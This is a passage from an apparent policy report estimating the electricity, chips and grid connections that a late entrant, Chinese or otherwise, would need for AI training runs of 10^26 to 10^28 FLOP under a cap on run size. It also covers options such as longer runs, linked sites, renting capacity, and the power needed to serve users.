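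Based on Tom's Hardware's figures, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization and a PUE of 1.2 uses 156 GWh on the Huawei system and 68 GWh on the Nvidia one. The Nvidia figure is slightly above the 62 GWh used elsewhere because it is based on a rack's full rated power. The last row of the table assumes 25% utilization to allow for Huawei's weaker software.

| System | Energy at 10²⁶ (GWh) | Average power at 10²⁶, 90 days (MW) | Average power at 10²⁷, 90 days (MW) |
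|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200, 40% utilization | 68 | 31 | 313 |
| Nvidia H100, 40% | 98 | 45.5 | 455 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384, 40% | 156 | 72 | 722 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384, 25% | 249 | 115 | 1,154 |

A Chinese run at 10²⁶ therefore needs about 41 MW more than the same run on GB200s, or 84 MW more if the software is as wasteful as in the last row. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) supports this calculation with data from a real site, a data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and the computing speed of 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent, compared with 1.85 kW from the CloudMatrix figures. The site also contains older 910B chips, which may explain the difference.

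The extra electricity costs little. The additional 88 GWh would cost about $5 million at the $56 per MWh that Tom's Hardware reports for some Chinese regions, or $10 million at Shanghai's price. Making the building large enough for another 34 MW of IT power would cost around $200 million at the Chinese construction price given earlier. The 107 CloudMatrix systems the run needs would cost more than both combined, at about $8 million each.

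China can probably supply the megawatts too. Patel and colleagues write that since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has, and they conclude that it is short of chips, not power. David Fishman, an analyst of Chinese electricity quoted in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), says the national reserve margin has never fallen below 80–100%, compared with about 15% on American regional grids, and that officials see data centers as a way to use up surplus power. This is largely one analyst's account, and if his margin counts solar and wind farms at their full rating, the dependable surplus is smaller. A data center would also still need substations to connect it to the grid. But Fishman's margin would have to be far too high for 72 MW, or even 722 MW, to be hard to find.

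Chips are much scarcer. Epoch AI traces the shortage to high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stock in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Half of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 will be a version with slower memory, designed for reading users' prompts and less suitable for training.

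Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. However, the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that developers can train on Chinese chips at extra cost but will prefer Western ones when they can get them.

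Horinger alone could finish a 10²⁶ run in 36 days at 40% utilization, or 58 days at 25%. A 10²⁷ run would take a year at the higher rate, or 19 months at the lower. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, reports that China also has an Alibaba site at Zhangbei with about 213,000 H20s, a slow chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia rates the H20 at about 15% of an H100's speed, so that site could reach 10²⁶ in roughly three months. Any Chinese entrant at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ therefore has to win chips or machine time from other users, and electricity is a secondary concern. At 10²⁸, a 90-day run would use nearly four years of Huawei's chip output.

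Imports could make power China's obstacle for the first time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States allowed three million H200s into China in 2026. It estimates that these would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also be enough for a 10²⁸ training run in a little over three months. The chips would draw 4.2 GW, about a fifth of the 20 GW of data centers China now has. Finding finished buildings with that much power might take longer than shipping the chips.

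### Needing fewer megawatts in one place

The simplest way round a power limit is to train for longer. Going from 90 days to a year cuts both the power and the number of chips needed by three-quarters, so it helps a Chinese entrant as much as a German one. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, it lowers the cost of chips and buildings from about $12 billion to $3 billion. But the run finishes nine months later, and a mistake that spoils it could waste a year instead of 90 days.

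If a run would take too long, the entrant would finish sooner by waiting for better chips. With a fixed number of megawatts and efficiency growing at a continuous rate g, this happens once the run is longer than 1/g. Growth of 34% a year gives g = 0.29, so the limit is about 3.4 years. This is much longer than the 14–15 months that EPRI cites for frontier developers, partly because that figure also accounts for better algorithms, which don't matter for a target in FLOP.

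Splitting training across several linked sites leaves the total power unchanged but allows smaller grid connections. Six sites of about 48 MW could do the work of one 290 MW campus. Usually, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their adjustments at each update. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each copy produces a terabyte of adjustments per update. If the model updates every ten seconds, sending them in that time takes a link of 0.8 terabits a second. A signal travels 2,000 km through fiber in about 10 milliseconds, so for this schedule the link's capacity and reliability matter more than its length.

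The best evidence that training can be split across distant data centers comes from Google. EPRI reported in August 2025 that Google had trained Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and that it had reportedly built linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Efforts to train across computers scattered around the world were far smaller. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, describes a network that China switched on in December 2025, linking 40 cities and supposedly reaching 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. The efficiency figure comes from the project's promoters and isn't evidence that anyone has trained a large model across the network.

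For a newcomer, linking sites is probably the hardest of these options. If it lowers utilization from 30% to 25%, the run uses 20% more chip-hours and energy. The entrant also has to lease or lay the fiber, and the other sites have to wait for the last one to get power. If the shortage is in the regional grid rather than at one substation, applying to the same utility for six sites doesn't help much. Even a campus that Epoch AI counts as one data center may not work as one computer, because Epoch groups buildings up to about 10 km apart whether or not a network joins them.

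For most entrants at 10²⁶, renting space is better than any of these options. At 10²⁷, a year-long run needs about 79 MW of IT power. At McKinsey's price for large tenants, the space would cost $142–190 million for the year, plus around $52 million for electricity if the rent excludes it. That is close to what an owner would pay, and the tenant avoids the wait. However, 79 MW of unleased space is hard to find.

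An entrant can also rent the chips along with the building, which removes both waits. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 could finish a 10²⁷ run in about 98 days. Attributing the full contract price to Colossus 1 puts the cost of those days at up to $4 billion. The same work would cost $1.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour, so anyone renting on this scale in 2026 may pay a large premium.

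Renting from abroad also leaves the entrant exposed to another government's decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. The order covered finished models, not rented chips, but a months-long training run in another country would be at least as easy to interrupt.

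Agreeing to cut demand at peak hours costs the least. If all 22 hours of the yearly shutdown mentioned earlier fell within a 90-day run, the run would take 1% longer. For a 10²⁶ run on B200s, the idle hardware would cost about $500,000. If the utility offers such terms, the entrant may get its connection years earlier in return.

### Power for experiments and for users

An AI company needs far more power than its largest training run uses. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, about 13 times that of the site where xAI trained Grok-3, and Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. The power needed for a single run may therefore understate the barrier to a late entrant.

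Experiments add to the electricity an entrant needs, and they matter most at 10²⁷. If the whole project needs 5.6 times the computation of the final run, as Olmo 3's did, a project with a 10²⁷ final run uses about 3,470 GWh on B200s. The 71 MW site that looked sufficient for a year-long final run would take five and a half years to supply that much. Finishing the project in two years would take nearly 200 MW. A two-year project would need only 20 MW for a 10²⁶ final run and 0.2 MW for a 10²⁴ one.

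But experiments are mostly separate jobs, so an entrant can run them in rented space at many sites without linking the sites. If copying published methods let the entrant skip three-quarters of the development work, the 10²⁷ project would need about 76 MW for two years.

The power needed to serve users is harder to estimate because it depends on how many there are and what they do. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Assume that the 500-billion-parameter model has a million users who each use 10,000 tokens a day, and that the chips reach 10% utilization because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Serving these users would take about 1 MW. Fifty million such users would need about 50 MW, more than the 90-day training run that could have produced the model. If a million of them instead used AI agents that each went through a million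 tokens a day, the agents alone would need about 100 MW.

A state that wants a model for its scientists or army can do without most of the power that a company needs to serve customers. Power for users can be spread across sites and added over time, so it limits what an entrant can do with a model more than whether it can train one. EPRI notes that OpenAI and Google have recently given similar amounts of power to training and to running models, so a commercial entrant should expect to need at least twice its training power in total.

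Serving customers with AI models also keeps grid queues long under a cap on training runs. McKinsey expects the world's AI data centers to grow from about 44 GW in 2025 to 155 GW in 2030. A hundred runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, all on B200s, would average 0.7 GW, less than 2% of the 2025 figure. Capping each run at that level might free the much larger amounts of power that companies plan to use for bigger runs, but they could still use the same connections to serve customers. EPRI points out that operators can switch training clusters to other work and have a strong financial reason not to leave them idle. So an entrant shouldn't count on a treaty to shorten its wait for a connection. That wait makes power a stronger barrier at 10²⁷ FLOP and above, where an entrant needs a large new connection.

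### Entrants that can jump the queue, or wait

Most of the waiting times in this report apply to private developers under normal rules, but a government can change the rules for its own project. China's central government has endorsed building somewhat ahead of demand, and more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centers, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. Local authorities help with subsidies. Elsewhere, a state could put its project first in line for a grid connection or take over a closed factory's connection. A large aluminum smelter draws several hundred megawatts, about what a 90-day training run at 10²⁷ FLOP needs.

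Giving a project priority makes power less of a barrier where the obstacle is paperwork or competing applicants. It does little for a country that lacks the lines. South Korea's government presumably wanted its east-coast line finished eight years ago, but its support didn't prevent the delay. Governments can also hold back private entrants, as developers in Texas found in August. For a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, a determined state should almost always be able to find the 30 MW required. At 10²⁷, it would need a strong grid and a willingness to switch off some existing demand.

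An entrant that seeks no revenue avoids most of the $543 million that a year's delay costs in Carnegie's model, and may save money by waiting. Hardware becomes 40% more cost-effective each year and energy efficiency rises by 34%, so a 10²⁶ FLOP training run that costs $66.5 million now would cost about $48 million if the entrant started a year later. A long wait for a grid connection would therefore matter less to this entrant than it does to OpenAI or Google.

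That holds only if the entrant hasn't spent the money yet. A finished building for the run that sits empty because it lacks a transformer ties up about $380 million. At an 8% cost of capital, that is $31 million a year, more than the saving from better chips. A state may also be racing a rival. And if governments lower the ceiling because algorithms have improved, an entrant that waits four years for a 10²⁷ campus could find that its planned run is no longer legal.
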